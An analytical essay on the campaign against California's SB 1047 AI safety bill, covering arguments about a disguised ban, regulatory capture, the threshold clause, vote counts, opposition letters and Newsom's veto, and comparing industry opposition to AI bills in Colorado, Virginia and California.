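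That is a ban on releasing some future models, which is much narrower than a ban on open models, let alone on AI development. It also would not do much to disguise a wider ban. In *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech*, Stability AI's policy chief, Brooks (2024), warned that the bill might "unintentionally suppress" open releases. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), a technical critique from June, argued that the bill's effect would be very different from what Wiener seemed to intend, and declined to discuss his goals. Both objections could be right regardless of what the sponsors wanted.

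### Unreliable beliefs and regulatory capture

Ball also made the argument about beliefs in his April piece. He thought Wiener had written the bill to satisfy a small group who saw the spread of AI as an existential risk, and he called the bill's references to models "escaping" from data centres science fiction. This would be a strong objection if a legislator's only reason to expect an AI-assisted disaster were the Center for AI Safety's word. But discounting a biased source only returns her to what she believed before hearing from it, and gives her no evidence that AI is safe.

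Kohler reported that Anthropic, which was building frontier models itself, also saw potential for serious misuse within one to three years, based on its work with biodefence and cyber experts. Covington's *California Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2024) notes that the bill's computing threshold matched the one in President Biden's executive order on AI. Ball would not have accepted the order as independent support, because he thought doomers had influenced it too. He may have been right, but that is a reason to look for better evidence about weapons and cyberattacks, which a legislator could do without resolving the debate about extinction.

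The capture argument has a plausible mechanism, because compliance costs burden small companies more than large ones, which have "armies of lawyers", as Andreessen Horowitz put it. Yet Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed the bill, which would be odd if they expected it to protect them. Until August the bill also required developers to publish uniform prices for access to their models, which an incumbent would be unlikely to ask for. Anthropic's role is harder to judge, because it gave the bill measured support after winning some amendments, and officials later accused it of capture over other rules.

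Ball had a different kind of capture in mind. He pointed out that people who draft a law are often well placed for jobs enforcing it, and he thought the safety movement wanted to be put in charge. The final text barred members of the bill's oversight board from having a financial interest in any regulated company. That would have excluded someone with shares in an AI company, but not someone who wanted to stop AI and had no financial interest in it.

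### The power to change the thresholds

Opponents' best evidence that the bill was a "first step" was a clause about which models it covered. From 2027, the proposed Frontier Model Division could have changed the computing thresholds by regulation. In theory, officials could have started with a few very large models and later extended the rules to smaller ones without another vote of the legislature.

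| Version of the bill (2024) | New models it covered | Who could change the computing threshold | Cost floors that officials could not change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-April | Over 10^26 operations, or likely to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size | Legislature only | None |
| Early June | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Legislature only | $100 million for new models |
| July 3 | The same until 2027 | Frontier Model Division, from 2027 | $100 million for new models, none for further training |
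| Final, late August | The same until 2027 | Government Operations Agency, with the board's approval, from 2027 | $100 million for new models, $10 million for further training |

The April rule was in one way worse for small companies than the clause opponents attacked later. As developers learned to do more with less computing power, cheap models would have matched the performance of a large 2024 model, and the bill would have covered them automatically. By June, the $100 million floor had ended this automatic coverage.

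The Assembly committee added the threshold clause. It explained in its analysis that the threshold should fall if models trained with 10^25 operations proved dangerous, or rise if models trained with 10^26 proved harmless. Wiener accepted the amendment, but the clause is poor evidence of what the Center for AI Safety had planned, because the committee added it and stated its reasons.

Andreessen Horowitz complained in August that the clause gave the division "unchecked discretion". This was wrong for new models, because the division had to follow scientific literature and accepted standards and could not change the $100 million floor. Since the bill calculated cost at market prices, the floor also set a minimum amount of computing power. Suppose that 10^26 operations cost $100 million in 2024 and that the price then halves. A developer now has to use 2 × 10^26 operations to spend $100 million,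 so officials could cut the computing threshold to 10^25, or to zero, without covering any more models. If 10^26 operations cost more than $100 million to begin with, a cut could cover some smaller models, but only ones that still cost over $100 million. *Guide to SB 1047*, by thezvi, a supporter of the bill, made the same point, that the computing threshold could exempt expensive models but never bring in cheap ones.

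The firm had a point about further training. The July text had no minimum cost for it, so the division could have set the threshold low enough that a startup adapting someone else's covered model would have become a regulated developer.

The August amendments closed that gap with a permanent $10 million floor. They also abolished the division, moved its power over thresholds to the existing Government Operations Agency, and required a nine-member board to approve any change. Chau wrote in From the New World that the division had been "eliminated in name only", and treated the board as the same body renamed. He was wrong about the renaming, because the July text already had both the division and the board, but he was right that much of the power survived. The agency also gained authority to write binding rules for audits, where the division could only have issued guidance. The amendments also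 loosened the test for new thresholds, which now had to apply to models that posed "significant" risk, where the July text had said the "greatest" risk. Calvin left this change out of his summary.

### When sponsors' aims are fair evidence

Opponents have a good argument even without claiming that a moderate bill is a disguised ban. No legislature can specify every decision that officials will make under a law. Where the law is vague, people who helped write it will often advise those officials, apply for jobs administering it and propose the next amendment, so their aims are fair evidence of how the law will develop.

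The February draft of SB 1047 gave critics good reason to consider its supporters' wider aims. Developers who did not qualify for the exemption had to implement "all covered guidance", which included safety standards generally recognised by experts in "academia or the nonprofit sector". Experts at safety nonprofits could therefore influence what the law required, so their aims mattered a great deal. The Center for AI Safety had also proposed strict rules for far smaller models earlier that year, so it was reasonable to expect it to press for lower thresholds.

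Some of this survived into the final bill. Its last sections directed courts to construe the law "liberally" to achieve its purposes. The bill also required operators of large computing clusters to record who was training big models and to be able to shut those customers down. Anyone enforcing a pause would need much the same records and controls, so a legislator could think each duty sensible and still worry about creating the means to enforce one.

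The argument against judging SB 1047 by its supporters' wider aims is that a law binds people through its text, and a ban would have required another law. By mid-April the bill had dropped the nonprofit standards, and the final text only required developers to "consider" official guidance. Courts interpret a law broadly to serve its stated purposes, but SB 1047's findings praised AI innovation and warned about weapons without mentioning a pause. The nine-seat board had one seat each for an AI safety expert, the AI industry and the open-source community.

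Many of the bill's backers did not want a ban. The committee's list of supporters includes the state council of the Service Employees International Union and the Latino Community Foundation alongside AI safety groups, and Anthropic could hardly have wanted to halt its own business. Most reforms also have some radical supporters. People who want to end meat eating support larger cages for hens, and if their support were enough to condemn a cage rule, hardly any rule about farm animals would survive. Radicals' support for a bill is still relevant, but opponents also have to show how the bill would help them win a ban.

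Wiener's next bill, SB 53 in 2025, is also some evidence of the sponsors' ambitions. It became narrower as it went through the legislature. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*, the amendments dropped independent audits and removed the attorney general's power to adjust definitions. But the bill is a weak test of those ambitions because Wiener wrote it after Newsom had vetoed SB 1047. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, its sponsors might have asked for more.

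### How much should a sponsor's views count?

This example uses illustrative numbers to give a sense of scale, since nobody has measured the real ones. A legislator is considering a bill that only requires AI companies to publish safety plans and report incidents. Before she knows who is behind it, she thinks there is a 2% chance that it will lead, within ten years, to a ban that would not otherwise have happened. Then she learns that its main sponsor supports a pause.

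How far she should move depends on how much more common such sponsors are among bills that lead to bans. Suppose that 60% of those bills have a sponsor who supports a pause, against 20% of the bills that lead nowhere near a ban. Out of 1,000 disclosure bills:

- 20 lead to a ban, and 12 of these have such a sponsor.
- 980 do not, and 196 of these have such a sponsor.

That makes 208 bills with a pause supporter behind them, of which 12 lead to a ban. Her estimate should therefore triple, from 2% to about 6%. She was right to take notice, but the bill will still almost certainly not lead to a ban. If people who favour a pause often back mild bills as better than nothing, the 20% might be 40%, and her estimate should rise only to 3%.

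If the same sponsor proposed a bill that let officials lower its thresholds without limit and issue binding guidance, the legislator might start with a 10% chance that it leads to a ban. His views would also be stronger evidence, because his allies would have powers to use. Suppose 80% of such bills that lead to a ban have a sponsor like him, as do 20% of those that don't. Of 1,000 such bills, 80 of the 100 that lead to a ban would have a sponsor like him, and so would 180 of the other 900. Her estimate therefore rises to 80 out of 260, or about 31%. Most of the difference between 6% and 31% comes from the text of the bill, which she can read and amend.

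She also has to avoid counting the same fact twice. If she already assumed that AI safety groups would be behind a bill like this when she estimated 2%, learning that they are should not change her estimate, and neither should hearing it again from other lobbyists. Even if she puts the chance of a ban at 6%, she still has to weigh that against any harm the reports might prevent, and consider that she could still vote against a ban if someone proposed one later.

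## Why was SB 1047 vetoed?

Whatever California's legislators made of the people behind SB 1047, most of them voted for it. The bill won all nine of its votes in 2024, and nobody voted no until it reached the Senate floor in May. Opposition then grew over the summer, even though Wiener kept accepting amendments that opponents had asked for. These are the official totals from the California Legislature:

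| Date (2024) | Who voted | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2 | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9 | 0 |
| April 23 | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11 | 0 |
| May 16 | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5 | 0 |
| May 21 | Full Senate | 32 | 1 |
| June 18 | Assembly Privacy Committee | 8 | 0 |
| July 2 | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9 | 1 |
| August 15 | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11 | 3 |
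| August 28 | Full Assembly | 48 | 16 |
| August 29 | Full Senate, on the Assembly's amendments | 30 | 9 |

The last two totals differ from the ones people usually quote. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, gave the Assembly vote as 49–15, and the next day's release, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, gave the Senate vote as 29–9. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) lists 48 ayes and 16 noes by name. Assembly members can change their votes afterwards if their colleagues consent, and one did so the same day on another bill. Probably an Assembly member switched from yes to no after the press release went out, and a senator added a late yes the next day. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* gave the Assembly vote as 41–9, a count that may have been taken before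 everyone had voted.

These discrepancies don't matter much. To override a veto, supporters would have needed two thirds of each house, including 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than the bill had received.

The June 18 vote is hard to reconcile with the idea that the bill failed because of its ties to the AI safety movement. The staff analysis for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened with a warning from current and former employees of AI companies, who listed human extinction among the possible results of losing control of AI. It also quoted the 2023 pause letter. Nobody on the committee voted no. The committee's own staff had already presented the connection to these legislators as a reason to act, so opponents did not have to reveal it.

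More legislators were willing to oppose the bill by late August. Seven Democrats and nine Republicans voted no in the Assembly. In the Senate, the noes rose from one in May to nine in August while the ayes fell by only two, so much of the new opposition probably came from senators who had not voted the first time. On August 19, Lofgren and a fellow House Democrat, Anna Eshoo, wrote to the Assembly's speaker, Robert Rivas, that the legislature should not approve the bill, but Rivas voted for it nine days later.

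That left Newsom, who received the bill on September 9.

### What opponents put in writing

Andreessen Horowitz made the most detailed case against the bill in its August 2 letter to Wiener. The firm's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, argued that SB 1047 would apply to startups, expose their officers to perjury charges, create new civil liability and push companies out of California. He thought its terms were vague and that it favoured closed models over open ones. He also warned that Chinese companies were catching up quickly, so this was "the worst time" for new burdens. He called the bill unconstitutional because states may not burden interstate commerce far out of proportion to the local benefits, and he thought the benefits to California were "essentially nil".

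These arguments vary in quality. Ramaswamy had a point about the shutdown duty, because in the July text its limit to models "controlled by a developer" applied only to modified copies. His claim that early-stage startups routinely spend over $100 million on training was weaker. His evidence was that many had raised more than that from investors, but a company can raise $100 million without spending it all on one model.

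He also made a plain mistake about computing power. He wrote that at least three existing models already exceeded a threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, and listed Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4. That threshold applied only to further training of a model the bill already covered. He had listed the three models because of the computing power used to train them from scratch, for which the bill's threshold was more than three times higher.

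The August amendments dealt with his complaints about perjury, further training and the shutdown duty. Only abandoning the bill could have answered the objections about interstate commerce or China.

Other opponents kept objecting after the amendments. NetChoice (2024), a technology trade group, wrote to Newsom with seven other organisations and acknowledged that the bill's supporters had adopted several changes "in good faith". But the groups said the changes could not fix the bill's basic problem, which was that it regulated the development of models rather than their misuse. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) praised "great improvements" but still wanted the bill rejected. If bad drafting had been the main problem, the amendments should have won over more of these opponents.

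In an August 21 letter, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, supported the bill's aim of making frontier models safe but wanted the federal government to write the rules (OpenAI, 2024). He argued that biological and nuclear threats were matters of national security, and that a patchwork of state laws would weaken the US against China. He thought states could deal with issues like deepfakes and bias in hiring. As Wiener pointed out in reply, the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024).

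Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, had the most standing among the academic critics. Li (2024) argued in *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm...* that a "kill switch" would make programmers afraid to build on open models, and that universities and small companies would suffer most. She called the bill's size threshold arbitrary and complained that the bill ignored bias and deepfakes.

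The table covers six of the main opposition texts from August. None mentions a pause in AI development or the donors behind the AI safety movement.

| Text | Extinction or "hypothetical" risk | Main objections |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz, August 2 | No mention | Startups, perjury, liability, open models, interstate commerce, China |
| Li, August 6 | No mention | Open models, university research, arbitrary threshold |
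| Lofgren (House Science Committee Democrats), August 7 | Prominent, the second of her main objections | Immature testing methods, open models, companies leaving |
| Lofgren and Eshoo, August 19 | Brief, one sentence on "speculative misuse" | Weak evidence, open models, federal responsibility, China |
| OpenAI, August 21 | No mention | Federal responsibility, national security, competitiveness |
| NetChoice and seven others, after the amendments | Prominent, with its own heading | Regulates development rather than misuse, compliance costs, vagueness |

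NetChoice and its allies came closest to attacking the beliefs behind the bill. They called the harms it addressed "entirely theoretical" and quoted researchers who had concluded that large language models posed no existential threat to humanity. But they didn't say that the bill's supporters feared such a threat, or that this fear discredited them.

Eight House Democrats from California, including Lofgren and Eshoo, repeated Lofgren's complaint about "hypothetical existential risks" when they asked Newsom on August 15 to veto the bill. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) quoted them as saying that it was skewed toward "extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks". CalChamber (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce's news service, reprinted Lofgren's original sentence and reported that a group of University of California researchers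 opposed the bill. But in their letter to the speaker after the amendments, Lofgren and Eshoo dropped the word "existential" and contrasted speculative misuse with scams and non-consensual pornography.

Kwon also quoted Lofgren, but he chose her warning that companies might leave California. He would have had trouble calling the risks hypothetical, because his chief executive had signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

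Most other opponents focused on economics and federal responsibility. In SIIA's *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024), a group of technology trade associations warned of damage to innovation, California's economy and national security. The AI Alliance, a coalition that favours open models, wrote about burdens on open-source developers and startups. Google and Meta also worried that the bill would hamper innovation, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Nancy Pelosi, former speaker of the US House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed" and "more harmful than helpful", according to Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024).

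These critics also drew on one another. *Lies and deception*, which Lovely wrote with another journalist, traced how Pelosi cited both Li and the House Democrats, and how OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the House Democrats. Lovely considered the kill-switch argument false and blamed Andreessen Horowitz for spreading it, which is somewhat unfair given the loose wording of the July text. He had a stronger case against the House Democrats' claim that developers would have to follow federal guidance that did not yet exist, because the bill never required them to follow it. By late August, a Democratic governor who wanted to veto the bill could cite Pelosi, eight members of Congress and a famous scientist, without relying on claims from investors or social media.

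### The veto message

In his September 29 veto message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of where people used a system, so a large model would face strict standards even for trivial tasks, while a small one making critical decisions would face none.

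Taken literally, Newsom's stated objection was that the bill was too narrow, which hardly any prominent opponent had argued. Andreessen Horowitz had complained that it would cover too many models. Li had also disliked the size threshold, but because she feared it would one day cover universities' models. The bill's $100 million floor did permanently exempt cheap models, but legislators had included it to protect small companies.

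Many people think governments should regulate AI according to its uses, and the European Union's AI Act partly does so. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and supported the bill, therefore went too far when he doubted that "a single person in the world" held the opinion Newsom had expressed. But this objection doesn't explain the veto well by itself. Newsom could have signed the bill and asked for another one on smaller models, and the veto left the large ones without these rules too. Zvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, also questioned how strict the standards were, since in his view the bill mostly required companies to have a safety policy, publish it and follow it.

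Newsom called SB 1047 "well-intentioned", agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, and said that safety protocols "must be adopted". He also rejected two of the opponents' favourite arguments: that there was "no problem here to solve", which was roughly NetChoice's position, and that California had no role in regulating threats to national security, which was close to OpenAI's. He never called the bill extreme, and he didn't mention a pause, human extinction, effective altruism or anyone's donors.

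If Newsom had been persuaded that the bill was a first step towards a ban, he would have had good reason to say so, since it would have made the veto easier to defend. He might have kept quiet to avoid insulting Wiener and the legislators who had voted for it. But he also endorsed the bill's purpose and promised to work on new legislation, which was more than politeness required.

However, someone in Newsom's office had probably read Lofgren's August 7 letter objecting to the bill, or something based on it. She wrote that she supported AI governance "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", and Newsom used exactly those words to describe the work of the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body that was writing guidance on AI risks. The phrase is long enough that coincidence seems unlikely. Lofgren also wrote that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy", and Newsom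 said the same of AI itself, but this is weaker evidence because the phrase is a cliché.

Newsom followed the same line of thought when he contrasted SB 1047 with bills he had signed, which he described as regulating "specific, known risks". On September 17, at the software company Salesforce's annual conference in San Francisco, he had already asked which of AI's risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical.

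So an objection to the bill's focus on speculative disasters probably reached the governor, at least in its mildest form. It may not have affected his decision, though, because officials often look for good phrases after they have made up their minds, and Lofgren's letter was a respectable source. Her argument was also about evidence, and she could have made it even if nobody had ever asked for a pause. She might have had less to object to, however, if the bill's sponsors had been worried mainly about deepfakes.

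### Economic worries and federal rules

There is better evidence that Newsom feared for California's AI industry. Near the start of his message, he noted that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he later warned against "curtailing the very innovation" that served the public. At the September conference, he had said he worried about a chilling effect on the industry, particularly on open-source developers.

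Newsom seems to have been wary of overregulating AI before most of the August letters. ALEC Action (2024), a conservative advocacy group, opposed the bill in June and noted that "even" Newsom had warned about overregulating AI at an early stage. If so, the summer's campaign against the bill targeted a governor already inclined to agree. But his decision did not look certain to everyone, since The Hill described weeks of scepticism about what he would do.

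This is speculation, but economic fear might also explain why the veto message made the odd objection that the bill left dangerous models unregulated. Few opponents had raised that objection, and a further bill could have met it. But a governor who makes it sounds tougher than the bill's author, whereas one who says that a safety bill would hurt large AI companies sounds as if he is protecting them.

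The preference for federal rules appears in more documents than the other objections, but is less closely connected to the veto. Lofgren and Eshoo said they had defended California's privacy and clean-air laws against preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, but thought the state should defer to Congress in this case. CCIA (2024), a trade association that joined several other groups in asking for a veto, argued that the bill would undermine federal efforts.

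Newsom answered that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. Lofgren praised the veto anyway and repeated that the federal government should handle the issue (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024). An advocacy group then wrote to Pelosi and other members of Congress who had sought the veto, asking them to lead on passing national versions of the parts of SB 1047 they had said they supported, starting with whistleblower protections (MacKenzie, *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*).

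CCIA may have been more useful to Newsom by suggesting what he could promise if he vetoed SB 1047. Its coalition said it could support an executive order or a different bill the following year, perhaps based on federal safety standards. Newsom did promise further action when he vetoed the bill, but that doesn't prove he got the idea from a trade group.

### Pressure from donors and allies

Nobody disputes that the industry lobbied hard. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) described an "intense lobbying campaign" by technology companies. Lovely reported that Andreessen Horowitz had hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist. Lobbyists in California have to register and name their clients, so readers can check whether the firm hired him. It is much harder to find out what the adviser told Newsom and whether it affected his decision.

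The account of donor pressure that supporters of the bill told most often comes from Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. His anonymous sources had worked to pass the bill and "wanted to tell their side of the story". They pointed first to Ron Conway, a billionaire investor and one of Newsom's closest allies. When Newsom faced a recall vote in 2021, Conway helped organise the technology industry against the recall and gave $200,000 of his own money. He later "apparently" lobbied against SB 1047. Alexander wrote that "something vaguely similar probably applies" to two other wealthy opponents of the bill, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan of Y Combinator.

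The evidence for this account is thin, though it is plausible because politicians do listen to people who helped them survive. Campaign records can confirm the donation but not a conversation three years later. The sources had just lost and had good reason to prefer money as the explanation. Alexander also admitted that he did not understand why Conway opposed the bill, since Conway's AI investments were no larger than many other people's. He offered little on Hoffman and Tan beyond a link to a Politico story.

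Alexander's theory is also difficult to disprove. Newsom signed over a dozen other AI bills that month, including some that technology companies disliked, which looks like evidence that he did not simply do what technology investors wanted. Alexander took these signatures as an attempt by Newsom to hide his motive. The veto also disappointed some of Newsom's allies. The actors' union and the state council of the Service Employees International Union both supported SB 1047, and unions matter at least as much as investors in California's Democratic politics. Anyone who blames donors therefore has to explain why investors prevailed over unions.

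Alexander also raised the possibility that Pelosi opposed the bill to deny Wiener a victory, as unnamed insiders believed. Wiener was the politician most likely to compete with Pelosi's daughter for her seat in Congress. Pelosi told KQED that her opposition had "nothing to do with elections". She represented San Francisco and had many supporters in the technology industry, so she would have had reasons to oppose the bill even without a family interest.

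On the day of the veto, Newsom announced a group of experts to advise California on AI safeguards, and Li was the first person he named. Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her startup, as Lovely pointed out, and she did not disclose this in her article. The firm may have influenced Newsom through her. The simpler explanation is that he trusted a well-known Californian scientist who thought the bill would do harm but had said publicly that she was not against regulating AI.

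Donor pressure and the "doomer" argument could both have contributed to the veto. If Conway, Hoffman and Tan did persuade Newsom, they may themselves have opposed the bill because they believed effective altruists wanted to shut the industry down. The argument could then have affected the veto without appearing in an official letter. Tan is the most likely example, since he had publicly mocked the bill's ties to effective altruism. But he also ran a startup incubator whose founders feared legal liability, and Alexander's sources did not describe what he or anyone else said to the governor.

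## Did industry fight state AI bills that had no link to ban campaigners?

If companies fought SB 1047 mainly because of its backers, they should have opposed bills with different backers less. Colorado's legislature in 2024 and Virginia's in 2025 each passed a bill on discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan. California's legislature passed two bills on companion chatbots in 2025. None of the four dealt with extinction, and campaigners for a ban had no visible part in writing them.

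Industry groups fought all four bills. Colorado's law never took effect, governors vetoed two of the others, and the fourth became law only after amendments weakened it.

### Colorado's discrimination law

Colorado's SB 24-205 covered "high-risk" systems, those that make or heavily influence decisions about things like jobs, loans and housing. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), companies that built or used such systems had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The final version of SB 1047 also required reasonable care. Companies that used high-risk systems in Colorado also had to assess the systems' effects, tell people when AI had played a substantial part in a decision about them, and let them appeal against an unfavourable one. Only the attorney general could enforce the Colorado law.

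On May 7, the day before the Colorado AI bill's final passage, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, to veto it. The Chamber complained that legislators had rushed the bill without checking whether existing laws covered the problem, and that small businesses would struggle with a patchwork of state rules. Chamber of Progress (2024) thought the bill's disclosure duties would reveal business secrets to competitors, and wanted Colorado to strengthen its civil rights laws instead.

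Polis signed the bill on May 17. A week later 16 groups told him, in AFSA's *SB24-205, Industry Concerns* (2024), that Colorado risked becoming an outlier and driving away startups and investors. Associations of lenders, payment companies and hospitals signed alongside the technology groups. The groups pointed out that a similar bill in Connecticut had just failed. Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, had threatened to veto it and said that no state should regulate AI alone.

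Polis already had doubts about the bill when he signed it, and wrote to legislators that he worried about its effect on the industry and about a patchwork of state rules (The Colorado Sun, 2024). About 200 technology executives and investors then protested. One of them, Dan Caruso, feared that a grocery store could face reporting duties because its tills used AI (The Colorado Sun, 2024). That seems unlikely, because tills don't make decisions about jobs or loans. On June 13, less than a month after the signing, Polis, the attorney general and the bill's main Senate sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, promised to narrow it. Their statement cited costs to local businesses and the difficulty of raising capital (State of Colorado, 2024).

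Legislators then spent almost two years failing to agree on how to change the law. In August 2025 Polis called a special session, mainly about the budget. Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act* counted four rival AI bills and more than 150 lobbyists. A coalition that included NetChoice and ALEC Action asked for "a brief pause" of the law, not of AI, in a letter that TechFreedom (2025) published. Alamosa Citizen reported that a deal to change how developers and users shared liability collapsed when technology companies rejected it. Legislators instead delayed the law's start from February to June 30, 2026. Representative Brianna Titone withdrew as a sponsor and, according to The Colorado Sun (2025), complained that big technology companies "do not want any liability".

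In April 2026 Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, and the Justice Department (2026) asked to join the suit. Harmeet Dhillon, head of its civil rights division, said such laws made companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

The next month legislators replaced the law. The new version drops the duty of care, the risk management programmes and the impact assessments, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by the privacy group EPIC. It mostly requires companies to tell people about AI's role in a decision, and lets those people correct their data and ask for human review. The 2024 law drew 29 no votes on final passage across the two houses. Its replacement drew seven, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

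According to News From The States, the replacement closely followed a draft by a working group that Polis had convened on the Colorado Chamber of Commerce's recommendation. The Colorado Technology Association testified for the replacement, but so did the state's American Civil Liberties Union branch, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB26-189* (2026). One sponsor of the original law blamed its fate on "massive amounts of money", according to Kiowa County Press' *'Massive amounts of money' doomed Colorado's landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026).

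Industry kept lobbying even after the weaker law passed. In October, the U.S. Chamber asked Colorado to wait at least a year after publishing its final rules before applying them (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*).

### Virginia's HB 2094

Virginia's bill was a narrower version of Colorado's law. It covered decisions on employment, lending, health care, housing and insurance, among others (Levi and Ridgway, 2025, *Veto of Virginia AI Bill Raises Questions About the Future*). The legislature passed it on party lines in February 2025, and Republican Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it on March 24.

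The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) sent Youngkin largely the same letter it had sent Polis nine months earlier. Both letters cited a forecast that AI would add $15.7 trillion to the world economy and a finding that some small firms were avoiding AI for legal reasons. This is about the clearest evidence available that a major opponent had a standard case against state AI bills, which it could use regardless of who had written them.

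Other opponents added to that case. ALEC Action (2025) argued that the Virginia bill's definitions could cover nearly all modern software. It also borrowed Andreessen Horowitz's argument that such laws protect big companies at the expense of "Little Tech". NetChoice said the bill followed a restrictive European model. In the Washington Examiner's *Critics of Virginia AI bill claim economy is at risk*, the head of Chamber of Progress warned that it could turn the state from an AI hub into a "ghost town".

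The R Street Institute (2025), a free-market think tank, cited China as well as Europe. It also told Youngkin that Virginia should not legislate on "speculative future fears about technologies that have not yet even been developed". That objection fits this bill poorly, because companies were already using AI to screen job applicants and set insurance premiums. R Street called the bill speculative even though it addressed discrimination, one of the demonstrable harms that Lofgren had accused SB 1047 of neglecting.

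In his veto message, *Governor's Veto* (2025), Virginia Governor Youngkin thought that existing laws already protected consumers, and that the bill would burden startups and leave the state with fewer jobs. He did not mention speculative fears, but he did warn against stifling the AI industry "as it is taking off". R Street had quoted Vice President JD Vance in its letter as saying, similarly, that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off". Youngkin may have got the phrase from Vance or R Street, but it is common enough that the match could be a coincidence.

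Consumer groups had criticised the bill for its loopholes, and Consumer Reports responded to the veto by urging legislators to aim higher, according to Pluribus News' *Youngkin AI veto signals growing anti-regulation push* (2025). The bill therefore had few enthusiastic defenders, which probably made it easier to veto. More than a dozen states considered similar bills that year, and by the time of Youngkin's veto, those in Georgia, Hawaii, Maryland, New Mexico and Vermont were dead or close to it. One advocate blamed short sessions and budget crises rather than the industry.

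### California's chatbot bills

AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, or engage in sexually explicit exchanges with them. Its author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chaired the Assembly committee that amended SB 1047 in June 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, sponsored the bill and that the state's paediatricians supported it.

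This comparison is imperfect because Encode, the youth group that co-sponsored SB 1047, is among the more than two dozen supporters listed in Common Sense Media's *Kids' Online Safety and Consumer Groups Urge Senate Passage of AB 1064*. But opponents don't seem to have used Encode's support against AB 1064.

As with SB 1047, opponents kept fighting after winning amendments. The California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025) says the changes significantly narrowed the bill. CCIA (2025) thanked legislators for them, then asked Newsom, on behalf of five trade groups, to veto the bill.

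CCIA's best argument was about the bill's definition of a companion chatbot. A system had to simulate a humanlike relationship, remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted emotion-based questions and sustain a personal dialogue. CCIA pointed out that most chatbots remember things and will talk about personal matters if asked. It thought that even checking whether a user needed anything might count as asking about emotions. That reading is a stretch, but the bill did not define an emotion-based question. CCIA's letter also raised a serious constitutional objection about older teenagers' right to receive information.

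CCIA's estimate of the cost to California was much weaker. In its worst case, the state would lose $2.7 billion to $40 billion a year in tax revenue by the end of the decade. This assumed that California would miss out on most of AI's economic benefits because a bill about children's chatbots had "effectively banned" most practical uses of AI. In a more modest scenario, companies moved 2,000 jobs out of the state, and the loss was about $44 million a year.

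Newsom vetoed the bill on October 13, 2025. He supported its goal but feared it might lead to a total ban on children's use of these products. Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed the veto on a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign". Like SB 1047's supporters, the group had an obvious reason to blame lobbying.

Newsom did sign SB 243, Senator Steve Padilla's milder bill on companion chatbots. The Daily Journal reported that the Assembly had by then removed the bill's outside audits, added exemptions and delayed enforcement, though the trade group TechNet still thought its definition of a companion chatbot was too broad. When SB 300 proposed tightening the new law a few months later, TechNet (2026) objected that nobody had yet seen how the existing version worked.

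### The same arguments with different labels

The table shows which arguments opponents used against each bill. It leaves out SB 243, and for Colorado it covers the fight over the original law.

| Argument | SB 1047 | Colorado SB 24-205 | Virginia HB 2094 | California AB 1064 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patchwork of state rules, or a job for Congress | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Harm to startups or small firms | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
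| Jobs or investment will leave the state | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vague or overbroad terms | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Competition with China | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Speculative harms | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A ban in practice | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Doomers, a pause in AI or safety donors | Yes, but not in the main letters | No | No | No |

A "no" only means that the argument is missing from the main letters and the press coverage, and someone may have made it on social media. Still, opponents used three of the arguments, including the one about startups, against all four bills. CCIA made the startup argument against AB 1064 in a separate statement, where it also claimed that the bill "effectively bans" some AI systems. Evidently opponents could call a bill a ban without a petition for one to cite, though AB 1064 did contain a real prohibition.

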